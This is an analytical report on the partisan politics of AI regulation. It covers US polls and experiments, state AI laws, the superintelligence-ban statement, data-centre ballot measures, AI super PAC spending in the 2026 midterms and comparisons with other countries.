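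Proposals varied in three features: their aim (protecting people's safety or strengthening innovation), who would write the rules (governments or technology firms), and where the rules would apply (nationally or internationally). Participants compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. A feature that made no difference to their choices would appear equally often in winning and losing proposals.

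Proposals aimed at safety won 56 per cent of the time and those aimed at innovation 44 per cent, a gap of 12 points. Proposals for rules written by governments, and for rules that applied internationally, each led the alternatives by only about 3 points.

The 12-point gap understates how often people preferred safety, because in about 43 per cent of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so safety could not decide the choice. In the other 57 per cent, people must have chosen the safety proposal about six times in ten to produce the overall figure (0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × 0.605 = 0.56). That is well below the 80 per cent in Fox's polls. Participants in the experiment had two other features to consider, and careless answers, which the main analysis included, pull the result towards 50 per cent.

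Lundgren and Tallberg found that left–right ideology had no significant effect on which rules people preferred, or on whether they wanted AI regulated at all. They had expected people on the left to be keener on government rules. People cared more about safety if they saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally. These results count against the idea that existing political values decide what people think about AI.

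But the result doesn't show that American parties agree. The researchers measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, which leave out religion, family and party loyalty. They also combined data from seven countries, so a division found only in the United States could disappear in the average.

Americans in the experiment had no clear preference between national and international rules. Voters in Fox's May 2026 poll were also evenly split, with 51 per cent for coordinating with other countries on AI regulation and 49 per cent for acting independently. But six in ten Democrats wanted coordination and six in ten Republicans wanted the US to act independently, a party gap of about 20 points.

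The invented proposals also named no politicians. If partisan gaps come mainly from leaders, they should shrink when no leader is mentioned, so the weak effect of ideology fits that explanation. Researchers could test it directly by adding a fourth feature, such as "Trump supports this proposal".

### Changing the words or the speaker

The idea of presenting AI risk in an audience's own moral language comes from research on moral reframing. In 2013 the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported that environmental messages usually appealed to harm and care, which liberals stress. When they instead described pollution as a violation of purity, the difference between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes largely disappeared.

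*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) summarises two possible effects of moral framing that later researchers have considered. Moral language that suits an audience may persuade it to accept an unwelcome message, or may just strengthen what it already thinks. Someone who wants conservatives to take loss-of-control risk seriously could describe superintelligence as a usurper of human authority under God, instead of asking for fairer technology. The same words might have no effect on a secular Democrat, or put them off. A message can therefore increase the number of worried people while widening the gap between the parties.

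Experiments on AI show that messages can change opinion, but they haven't tested moral reframing in this way. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) presented AI's environmental effects to 2,142 Americans as either good or bad. Positive messages made people more optimistic, reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. But the positive and negative messages made different claims about the world, whereas moral reframing keeps the same claim and changes the value it appeals to.

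*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) measured the effect of a longer message. At Harvard University in March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a talk and debate about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

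This suggests that opinions are easiest to change while people know little about AI, and that politicians as well as campaigners could therefore influence them. But the audience had chosen to attend and was already unusually worried, and there was no comparison group. Some may have changed their estimates out of politeness to the speakers, and nobody knows whether the new estimates lasted.

The speaker's identity may matter as much as the words. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment, begun in September 2025, in which Democrats and Republicans discussed political issues such as tariffs with a chatbot that took on a party identity. Sometimes the chatbot belonged to the other party but agreed with them. Defying partisan expectations in this way reduced polarization. The experiment concerned how partisans see each other, not what they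 fear from AI, but it suggests that a Republican who agrees with Democrats about AI might ease hostility between the parties.

The bosses of AI companies are unusual messengers because they warn about their own products. About half of Americans in Politico's poll thought the bosses believed their warnings that AI could kill everyone, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. Advice about the best messenger for AI risk is still mostly guesswork, because researchers don't seem to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people to hear the same warning from a company boss, a pastor, Trump or a Democrat.

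One new experiment varies participants' sense of identity instead. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which was due to run from August to November 2026, asks some participants to reflect on their economic identity before they divide $100 among four organisations concerned with different effects of AI. If people give more to job retraining after thinking of themselves as workers, campaigners could change people's priorities without changing their beliefs about AI.

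### What happened in state legislatures

Legislative debates offer better evidence about framing than many experiments, because legislators have to vote. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports four case studies of AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022, and a survey of 129 state legislators.

Idaho legislators debated software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters of regulating it first warned of racial bias, which opponents called speculative. The sponsor, a Republican, then stressed the need to see how the "black box" worked. The bill narrowly passed its committee, and legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free from bias. The amended bill, which gave the public access to information about the software, passed unanimously.

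The new frame won votes, but it also changed the law, so that defendants gained a right to inspect the software but lost a guarantee that someone had checked it for bias. The American Bail Coalition's strong support for the bill was an influence besides framing, and the software could help replace the bail system.

Illinois moved in the opposite direction. In 2019 both parties supported a law that required employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against a measure that required employers to report applicants' race if they relied on AI to choose candidates for in-person interviews. The second measure raised the subject of race and also gave businesses more work, so either could explain their opposition.

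Two Colorado laws suggest that witnesses also affect whether a bill divides the parties. In 2021 civil rights and consumer groups supported rules against discrimination by insurers' algorithms, while insurers and chambers of commerce opposed them. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later six academics supported limits on facial recognition, and the bill won some Republican votes, including from vocal opponents of the insurance law. But Republicans may have disliked government surveillance more than insurers' pricing.

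In the survey, Democratic and Republican legislators also agreed more about AI's risks than about how to address them. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, but 67 per cent of Democrats and only 38 per cent of Republicans preferred formal government regulation to looser oversight. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators invited took part, and the case studies left out bills that failed. Still, public opinion in 2026 followed a similar pattern.

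Jobs could also divide the parties on AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey that sorted about 6,000 Americans and Canadians into four groups by how they thought AI would affect the economy. Those who expected it to replace workers wanted to slow or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education. These beliefs already partly matched party preferences, so a politician who campaigned on either remedy could widen the partisan gap without changing anyone's mind about how dangerous AI is.

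### The comparison with climate change

Climate change shows how far leaders can divide a public that once largely agreed. In the late 1990s Gallup found almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats on whether the effects of global warming had begun, but by 2008 the gap exceeded 30 points. That year Newt Gingrich, a Republican former House speaker, still appeared with the Democratic speaker, Nancy Pelosi, in an advertisement calling for climate action. Three years later, while running for president, he called making the advertisement the dumbest thing he had done in recent years.

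The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of news coverage of climate change and found that it carried more messages from Democrats than from Republicans. Republican voters seemed to react against the Democratic messages, as well as following their own leaders. If the same happens with AI, Bernie Sanders's campaign to ban superintelligence could make some Republicans less worried about it, even if Trump says nothing.

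Fox's December 2025 poll found more voters at the extremes on climate change than on AI. On climate change, 34 per cent were extremely concerned and 20 per cent not at all concerned, compared with 32 and 10 per cent on AI. In 2013, only 13 per cent were extremely concerned about climate change, while 19 per cent were not at all concerned. These national figures don't measure the party gap, but few voters have yet decided that AI is nothing to worry about.

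The comparison fails partly because leaders within each party still contradict each other about AI, and voters don't clearly prefer either party on the issue. When Fox News asked in April 2026 which party would handle AI better, 51 per cent of voters chose the Democrats and 46 per cent the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. In Annenberg's spring survey, 22 per cent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans thought Harris would have handled AI regulation about as well as Trump. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, thinks the public is "waiting to see what politicians will do".

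Oil companies spent years casting doubt on climate science, whereas the heads of several AI companies publicly warn that their technology could be catastrophic. Republicans who trust business more than government can therefore hear the warning from a source they trust. Personal experience may also limit how much politicians can shape opinion, since a worker who loses a job to a chatbot knows what happened without hearing it from a politician.

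In another respect, AI may be easier to polarise than climate change. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet, but AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of losing control of AI, so a politician on either side can find a respected expert to quote. The parties also took about ten years to divide over climate change. ChatGPT is only four years old, so the parties' present agreement about AI's dangers may not last.

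## Have alliances across left and right changed anything?

Since 2025, people who usually oppose each other have together defeated a federal ban on state AI laws and voted for limits on data centres in dozens of places. They have passed far fewer laws of their own, because they agree more easily on what to stop than on what should replace it.

### A ban on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 call for a six-month halt, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in", as quoted in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

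The signers included Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck from the right, and Susan Rice, who served in the Obama and Biden administrations. Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates and seven former members of Congress from both parties.

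The preamble, quoted in Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*, lists the signatories' fears, from economic obsolescence to lost freedom and dignity to human extinction. A populist could sign because of jobs, a priest because of dignity and a safety researcher because of extinction, without having to accept the others' reasons.

The sentence leaves out most of what a law would need. Companies train each model to be somewhat stronger than the last, and the signatories don't say at what point a model would count as superintelligence and become illegal to train. They also don't say how many scientists must agree to make a broad consensus, so it is unclear whether a few dissenters could keep the ban in place or get it lifted. This matters because Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree sharply about the danger. "Public buy-in" could mean a referendum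 or a favourable opinion poll, in America or worldwide.

The signatories would probably disagree most about enforcement. A ban would have to be international to work, since other countries could otherwise carry on, but most Republicans in Fox's May 2026 poll wanted the United States to regulate AI independently. A petition only has to state an aim, though, and far fewer people would have signed one that settled all these points.

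The public seems to share the aim. In a Future of Life Institute poll reported in Futurism's *Steves Unite*, about 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should build superintelligence until it was proven safe or controllable. The institute campaigns for the ban, but a public affairs firm, Bryson Gillette, got a similar result from 1,000 registered voters in September 2026. Of those voters, 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligence, and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

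The statement has not led to a ban. The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) reported that many people in the industry and the government opposed such pauses as a threat to innovation and growth. Bernie Sanders announced his bill almost a year after the statement, and he proposed a permanent ban, while the signatories had asked for one that could end. Trump has since adopted "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so anyone drafting a ban now has to define the term first.

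### Data centres: one vote, several reasons

Opposition to data centres has produced more definite results. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict them, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry lost 40 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). According to Gage, almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

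Voters complained about electricity costs, land use and local control, according to the Fox Business report *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution to these complaints, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years.

In Texas the dispute was largely about tax. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres will cost about $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural counties in particular had understood that "the same people who are closing our schools" were giving billions to data centres.

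These voters can all support the same measure, but different things would satisfy them.

| Reason for opposing a data centre | What would remove the objection | Would building it elsewhere be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher power bills | The company pays for its own electricity and grid connections | Only if the new site is on a different grid |
| Land, water and noise | A better site or a cleaner design | Yes |
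| Tax breaks | The state ends the exemption | Not if the same state pays |
| Dislike of large technology companies | Less power for those companies | No |
| Fear of AI itself | Fewer data centres anywhere | No |

A company can therefore split the opposition by meeting some of its demands. If it promised to pay for its own power, neighbours worried about their bills might change sides, while people who fear job losses or loss of control would not. It could also build in the next county. So 40 local defeats don't necessarily mean that companies will build less computing capacity, though they make finding sites slower and more expensive. A national moratorium would prevent companies from moving to another county to build. Sanders has proposed one, and an article in The Nation (2026) urged the left to unite behind it.

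The 40 results also overstate how strongly Americans as a whole oppose data centres, because measures reach the ballot mostly in places where opponents are already organised. In Annenberg's summer survey, a clear majority, but far from everyone, opposed new data centres nearby.

Some conservatives think the alliance is a fraud. Curtis (2026) makes that charge on the conservative site Townhall, in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*. But the charge is about organisers, and even if left-wing donors do pay for some campaigns, Republican residents can still have their own reasons to object. Most Republicans in Annenberg's survey opposed a data centre near them, and they have the same electricity bills and water supply as their Democratic neighbours.

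### The money in the midterms

Most of the AI money in the midterms went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on an election as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Gage puts their spending at $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million from industry groups and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counts $79 million by 3 November. Both totals come from filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The larger total has the earlier date, so late spending can't explain the difference. The two trackers probably include different committees.

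Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) finds that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups. Unlike the much lower figure above, this total measures what donors gave, including money for groups that don't disclose their donors and money that nobody had spent by election day.

Some of the support for stricter rules comes from within the AI industry. Anthropic is the main funder of the Public First network, which supports safety rules. The network has one committee for Democrats, led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, and another for Republicans, led by former Republican congressman Chris Stewart. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology money in politics, notes that critics think Anthropic's preferred policies would help its own business.

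The table shows the results that Gage lists for each network.

| Network | What it wants | Main funders | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One light federal law in place of state laws | Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Lost all three of its competitive races |
| Public First | Binding safety rules | Anthropic | Four Democrats won; four of five Republicans lost |
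| Guardrails Alliance | To make AI-industry money politically toxic | AI-industry employees and teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democrats who stand up to the industry | Democratic donors | All six candidates it opposed lost |

Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, received the most support. Estimates of the AI money behind her range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million.

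Gage also counts Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina among Leading the Future's general-election losses. But White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, shows that the network spent its $509,000 supporting her in the primary, which she won. Gage credits the last two networks in the table with going "11 for 11", but this counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both opposed him, so together they defeated ten people.

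The November general election was also a small part of the contest, with only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending going to contested general-election races. The two largest networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises these figures from an Intercept analysis, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which describes AI groups changing tactics as both parties' voters turned against the industry. The super PAC Leading the Future still had $34 million in late October. Its most important success had come in June, when Alex Bores lost his primary in New York. Bores thought the spending had at least "served to elevate the issue of AI".

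Sources disagree about spending in that primary. Bot Mutiny says the two networks spent $21.3 million in total for and against Bores, while Gage says Bores's supporters alone spent that much and his opponents spent another $8.2 million. White's totals fit Gage's account better. AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $105.6 million on the primary and the Senate races in Ohio and Nebraska, and subtracting about $64 million for Ohio and $14 million for Nebraska leaves roughly $27 million for the primary.

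### A Democratic year

Common Dreams reported that Democrats flipped seven Senate seats and 43 House seats. Nearly any group that supported Democrats or attacked Republicans that year would have looked effective. Simply predicting that Democrats would win and Republicans would lose would have been correct for eight of Public First's nine candidates, Leading the Future's three losing candidates, all Republicans, and nine of the ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together defeated.

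In the race for Florida's 25th district, the usual sides were reversed. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Party, rather than the candidates' backers in the AI debate, predicted the result. But one race can't prove that AI money made no difference, and Moskowitz was already a congressman.

Two results went against the general trend toward Democrats. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a Republican, kept his seat, but Public First had spent only $263,000 to help him, all of it in his primary, while the cryptocurrency industry spent $13.5 million against his opponent. In California, Guardrails Alliance opposed Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat, who lost. His defeat is the group's best evidence of influence, because the trend can't explain it.

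Money didn't decide the Ohio Senate race. Sherrod Brown beat Husted even though cryptocurrency groups spent $64 million to help Husted. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together planned $2.5 million in ads against Husted and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas.

Many advertisements funded by AI super PACs weren't about AI. For the investigative group Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One told Utah voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior". If advertisements like these win votes, they do so by appealing to partisan feeling, so the winner can't claim that voters endorsed a position on AI.

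AI may still have mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined AI with data centres, and the answers don't show which candidates benefited. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Time), Chow (2026) argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews attacked Graham as "Data Center Darline" and won a Senate seat in a strongly Republican state. But Democrats gained seats all over the country, partly because Trump was unpopular.

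Data centres may also have contributed to the Democratic wave by turning some voters against Republicans. To estimate how much, analysts could compare districts where a company planned a data centre with similar districts where none did. If the Republican vote share fell by the same amount in both, the issue probably changed few votes beyond the general swing.

### The Alliance for a Better Future

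Accounts of the midterms disagree about the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative spender. Gage describes it as a "pro-AI group backing Republicans" and lists it as an ally of Leading the Future. But a coalition of that name launched on 23 March 2026 to oppose technology companies that want freedom from regulation. Its members include the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026).

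Littlejohn's *Fighting for a Better Future*, the coalition's own account, traces it to a chat group of conservatives who fought the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Their slogan was "no preemption without protection", meaning that Congress should override state laws only if it passed strong safeguards for families, workers and communities. In its launch notice, *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), Alliance for Better Future promoted a video of parents whose children had been harmed by chatbots. Congress.wiki's *Alliance for a Better Future*, which summarises lobbying filings, describes the group as a Virginia non-profit that lobbies on children's online safety, privacy and intellectual property.

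White reports that the spender, by contrast, paid for an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". It spent about $2.1 million on four Republican Senate candidates, Susan Collins, Mike Rogers, Ashley Hinson and Marshall, all of whom lost.

A similar name may have added to the confusion. Alliance for the Future, a separate Washington non-profit, opposes what it calls "the escalating panic around AI" and fits Gage's description much better. But White lists the spending under Alliance for a Better Future.

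There is most likely only one Alliance for a Better Future, the socially conservative group. It calls itself "pro-innovation" and planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026 on lobbying and public campaigns, and a conservative group can support rules for AI but not want Sanders to write them. The shared name doesn't prove that the spender and the coalition are the same group, but the spender's FEC registration would confirm it if it lists the coalition's officers.

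If they are the same group, the Kansas race shows that allies can split at election time. Tomorrow Together and the Alliance for a Better Future both want stricter AI rules, but one spent money to defeat Marshall and the other spent money to support him.

### Blocking laws and passing them

Most joint successes of the left and right have involved blocking something. Senators from both parties voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. They had different reasons, and they didn't have to agree on a replacement. Supporters of a bill have to agree on one text, including who enforces it and what the penalties are, and each decision may drive away allies.

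Opponents of preemption also have to block every attempt to override state AI laws, because its supporters need to succeed only once. Trump and congressional leaders were trying again by the time Demand Progress, a progressive group, launched a website to track Leading the Future's spending.

Still, these alliances can do more than block. Voters who approved limits on data centres made binding local law, even if they mostly agreed on what to refuse. Mousicos wrote just before the midterms that no federal AI laws had passed, which is true of general rules but overlooks the Take It Down Act, signed by Trump in May 2025. That law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and its chief Senate sponsors were the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The GUARD Act, with a similar mix of sponsors, has got as far as unanimous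 approval in committee.

Both bills deal with a narrow harm to people voters can easily picture, and supporters don't have to agree about AI in general. State bills seem to follow a similar pattern. Idaho's bill on court software, for example, passed unanimously only after legislators narrowed it.

Any new federal law will need votes from both parties. Democrats will hold about 54 of the 100 Senate seats from January 2027, and most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so at least six Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators, including 13 Republicans, as well as two-thirds of the House. Democrats can issue subpoenas without Republican votes, and Senator Ed Markey has already promised technology executives a large number of them, Stanciuc reports.

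This makes the defeat of Republicans backed by the AI safety camp more serious for that camp than the overall results suggest. In July, Public First Action, the non-profit behind the network, announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Four of the five Republicans its network supported then lost, so it gained allies in the new majority but few among the Republicans whose votes a law would need.

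## Do the same divisions appear outside the United States?

Only some of the American divisions appear in other countries. In most of the wealthy democracies Pew has surveyed, people on the right are more likely than people on the left to trust the United States to regulate AI. There is little evidence that left and right abroad differ in how much they fear AI. Several of the fiercest American disputes depend on American institutions.

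### Concern and trust in 25 countries

The broadest evidence comes from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), which reports Pew surveys of 28,333 adults in 24 countries and two separate American samples, all from the first half of 2025. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, tying the United States with Italy for the highest share. The median country's share was 34 per cent, and South Korea had the lowest, at 16 per cent.

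Pew breaks concern down by age, sex, education and internet use, but not by ideology or religion, so the survey can't show whether conservatives in other countries are more concerned about AI than people on the left. Concern differs by age far more in other countries than in the United States. In Greece, 59 per cent of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18 per cent of those under 35. The American gap was 7 points, the smallest among the 19 countries with a measurable gap.

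Pew does report results by ideology when it asks whether people trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. The table shows the share who did in selected countries.

| Country | On the left | On the right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 15% | 53% | +38 |
| Canada | 21% | 47% | +26 |
| United States | 31% | 56% | +25 |
| Spain | 21% | 45% | +24 |
| United Kingdom | 29% | 46% | +17 |
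| Germany | 24% | 41% | +17 |
| Israel | 64% | 77% | +13 |
| France | 16% | 27% | +11 |
| Turkey | 30% | 16% | −14 |

In 15 countries, including the US itself, people on the right trusted the US more on AI than people on the left did. Australians on the right trusted it about as much as American conservatives did. Pew did most of these interviews in the first months of Trump's second term, and people everywhere who liked the US also trusted it more on AI. The answers therefore probably reflect people's feelings about the US under Trump more than their views on AI.

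By contrast, only 43 per cent of Germans with a favourable view of the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany (AfD) trusted the European Union (EU) to regulate AI, compared with 78 per cent of other Germans. In the United Kingdom, the figures were 46 per cent for people with a favourable view of Reform UK and 63 per cent for everyone else.

In most countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party also had more trust in their own country's ability to regulate AI. Evidently, some people in other countries, like Americans, judge AI regulation by who is in charge of it. But Pew asked this only once, so its data can't show whether opinion abroad reverses after a change of government, as American opinion did.

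### Fear and voting in Germany

A German survey comes closer to measuring whether fear of AI follows party. The polling firm Forsa interviewed 1,506 people for the German government in June 2023. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed their answers with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each answer has probabilities attached and arrows join the answers that depend directly on one another. A computer looks for the diagram that best fits the data, which helps researchers tell whether voting is linked to support for regulation directly or through some other opinion.

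Ninety per cent of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI. Support was 93 per cent among those who thought the EU's planned rules were too lax, 92 per cent among those who thought they were appropriate, and 73 per cent among those who thought they were too strict. Cremaschi and colleagues conclude that people's support for legal rules depends largely on whether they think current efforts are adequate, and that people don't simply follow partisan cues.

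Their network supports only part of this. It contains a direct link from voting intention to support for legal requirements, which 94 per cent of left-wing voters and 88 per cent of right-wing voters wanted. Voting intention had no measurable effect on whether people found the EU rules adequate, so ideology and that judgement affected support separately. The direct link disappeared only among people who saw AI at least partly as an opportunity.

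The study attributes 33 per cent of the variation in support to views of the EU rules and 13 per cent to voting intention. These are probably shares of only the variation that the network can predict. Nine in ten people gave the same answer about legal requirements, and most of the difference comes from the 11 per cent who thought the EU rules too strict. But the study's percentages imply that views of the rules explain only 4 or 5 per cent of the differences between people's answers. Most respondents (77 per cent) hadn't heard of the EU rules before giving an opinion on them.

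About 70 per cent of the Germans surveyed feared that AI would become uncontrollable, and voting intention explained practically none of the variation in this fear. Germans on the left and right therefore seem to have been about equally afraid of losing control of AI, while differing slightly over legal rules. Americans in 2026 are similar, except that their disagreement over regulation looks larger. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment found that left–right ideology had no effect on support for regulation. But the German study put all right-wing voters in one group, which would hide any difference between the centre-right and the AfD, and its data date from seven months after ChatGPT's release.

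### Britain

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister, told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants the group's members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the compact's four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should check their work. AI should serve purposes such as medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

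Burnham was talking specifically about the risk of losing control of AI. He read from a letter by the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, which warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute called this highly uncertain. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister also credited Rishi Sunak, a Conservative predecessor, with founding the institute. This is comparable to Trump thanking Biden for an AI safety agency.

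The parties still disagree about policy. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, had already gone further than Burnham in September by calling for a treaty to "press pause on super-intelligent AI". Alencar (2026) reports in *Ed Davey calls for AI ‘pause’ as Burnham inks US-UK tech deal* that an international agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy would oversee it. Davey called this a "liberal solution" because he thinks the underlying problem is concentrated power. Bernie Sanders supports a similar policy for socialist reasons. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, warned that AI companies "won't come here" if Britain overregulates, according to Koopman (2026), in *Kemi Badenoch*. Most pro-business Republicans would agree with her.

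Labour is divided too. PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reports that the party's AI minister wants a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism". Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact* reports that Morgan McSweeney, a former Downing Street chief of staff, denied that the issue was about left and right and called it a contest of "democrats against authoritarians". American politicians who want to build AI faster make much the same argument about China.

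It is less clear whether British voters divide by party. A review by NatCen (2025), a social research institute, found only small links between people's politics and their views on AI uses such as self-driving cars. *UK Compass*, a voter study from a little-known publisher, reports that people who have left Labour since the 2024 election are more worried about AI than those who stayed. Among those who left, people who no longer trust the state to act tend to move to Reform UK, and people who do trust it tend to move to the Greens. If the finding is right, fear of AI can lead voters either right or left. But it may not be why they left Labour, since insecure work might make people both fear AI and turn against the government.

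### Hungary

American traditionalists have found an audience in Budapest. In June 2025 Jared Hayden of the Institute for Family Studies was a guest at a summit on technology and society hosted by the Mathias Corvinus Collegium, a college and think tank that Viktor Orbán's government endowed. He told *Hungarian Conservative* that Congress had repeated an earlier mistake by considering a ban on state AI laws. In the 1990s it shielded small internet companies from liability for what their users posted, so as not to stifle them, and they grew into giants with little reason to build safer platforms. Hayden would prefer governments to build family policy into the research they fund, before products reach the market.

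The interview shows that the argument has reached beyond the United States, but Hayden is an American discussing American law, so it isn't independent evidence that social conservatives everywhere fear AI. Hungarian Conservative's *Seven Conundrums of Artificial 'Intelligence'* is a better guide to the Hungarian argument. Readers of First Things would recognize much of it, including the image of God, the dignity of work, and children who learn to treat people as interfaces. It differs from most American traditionalist writing in two ways.

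One of the essay's concerns is national sovereignty. It argues that Hungarians will import foreign values with the software if companies in California or Beijing decide what counts as "harmful" or "true", and that models trained mostly on English-language data may favour secular norms over local traditions. It calls this "cultural colonization" and supports national AI projects that work in the country's own language. American conservatives also complain about values from San Francisco, but they can ask their own government to act.

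The Hungarian essay also raises environmental concerns, opening with the electricity and water that data centres use. It treats restraint as a Christian duty to tend the garden. Environmental harm divided Democrats and Republicans more than any other harm in Annenberg's survey, but the essay shows that conservative Christianity does not require this division.

Ordinary Hungarians did not seem especially alarmed about AI in early 2025, when 33 per cent told Pew they were mainly concerned about it, close to the international median. Fifty-six per cent trusted the United States to regulate AI, the highest share in any European country surveyed, and supporters of Fidesz, Orbán's party, were more trusting than other Hungarians. That fits awkwardly with the fear of California expressed in the essay, unless Fidesz supporters trust Trump's government but not American companies, a position many of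 Steve Bannon's followers would share.

### Turkey, and the missing evidence on religion

Turkey was the only country Pew surveyed where people on the left were significantly more likely than people on the right to trust the United States to regulate AI. Poushter and colleagues don't explain why. The most likely reason is that many people on the Turkish right are religious conservatives whose nationalism makes them suspicious of American power. Among Turks who liked the United States, 57 per cent trusted it on AI, compared with 12 per cent of those who didn't. Being right-wing or religious evidently doesn't make people trust the United States when their politics gives them reasons to resent it.

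There is very little survey evidence on how Islam, Hinduism or Buddhism affects views of AI risk. Pew surveyed several countries where these religions are widespread but published no results by religion, so the figures below describe whole populations.

| Country | Mainly concerned about AI | Gave no answer on concern | Had heard a lot about AI | Trust own country to regulate AI | Trust China to regulate AI |
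|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 32% | 5% | 18% | 74% | 64% |
| Turkey | 26% | 20% | 19% | 60% | 32% |
| India | 19% | 26% | 14% | 89% | 27% |
| Japan | 28% | 1% | 53% | 41% | 7% |
| South Korea | 16% | 1% | 21% | 55% | 21% |
| United States | 50% | 1% | 47% | 44% | 13% |

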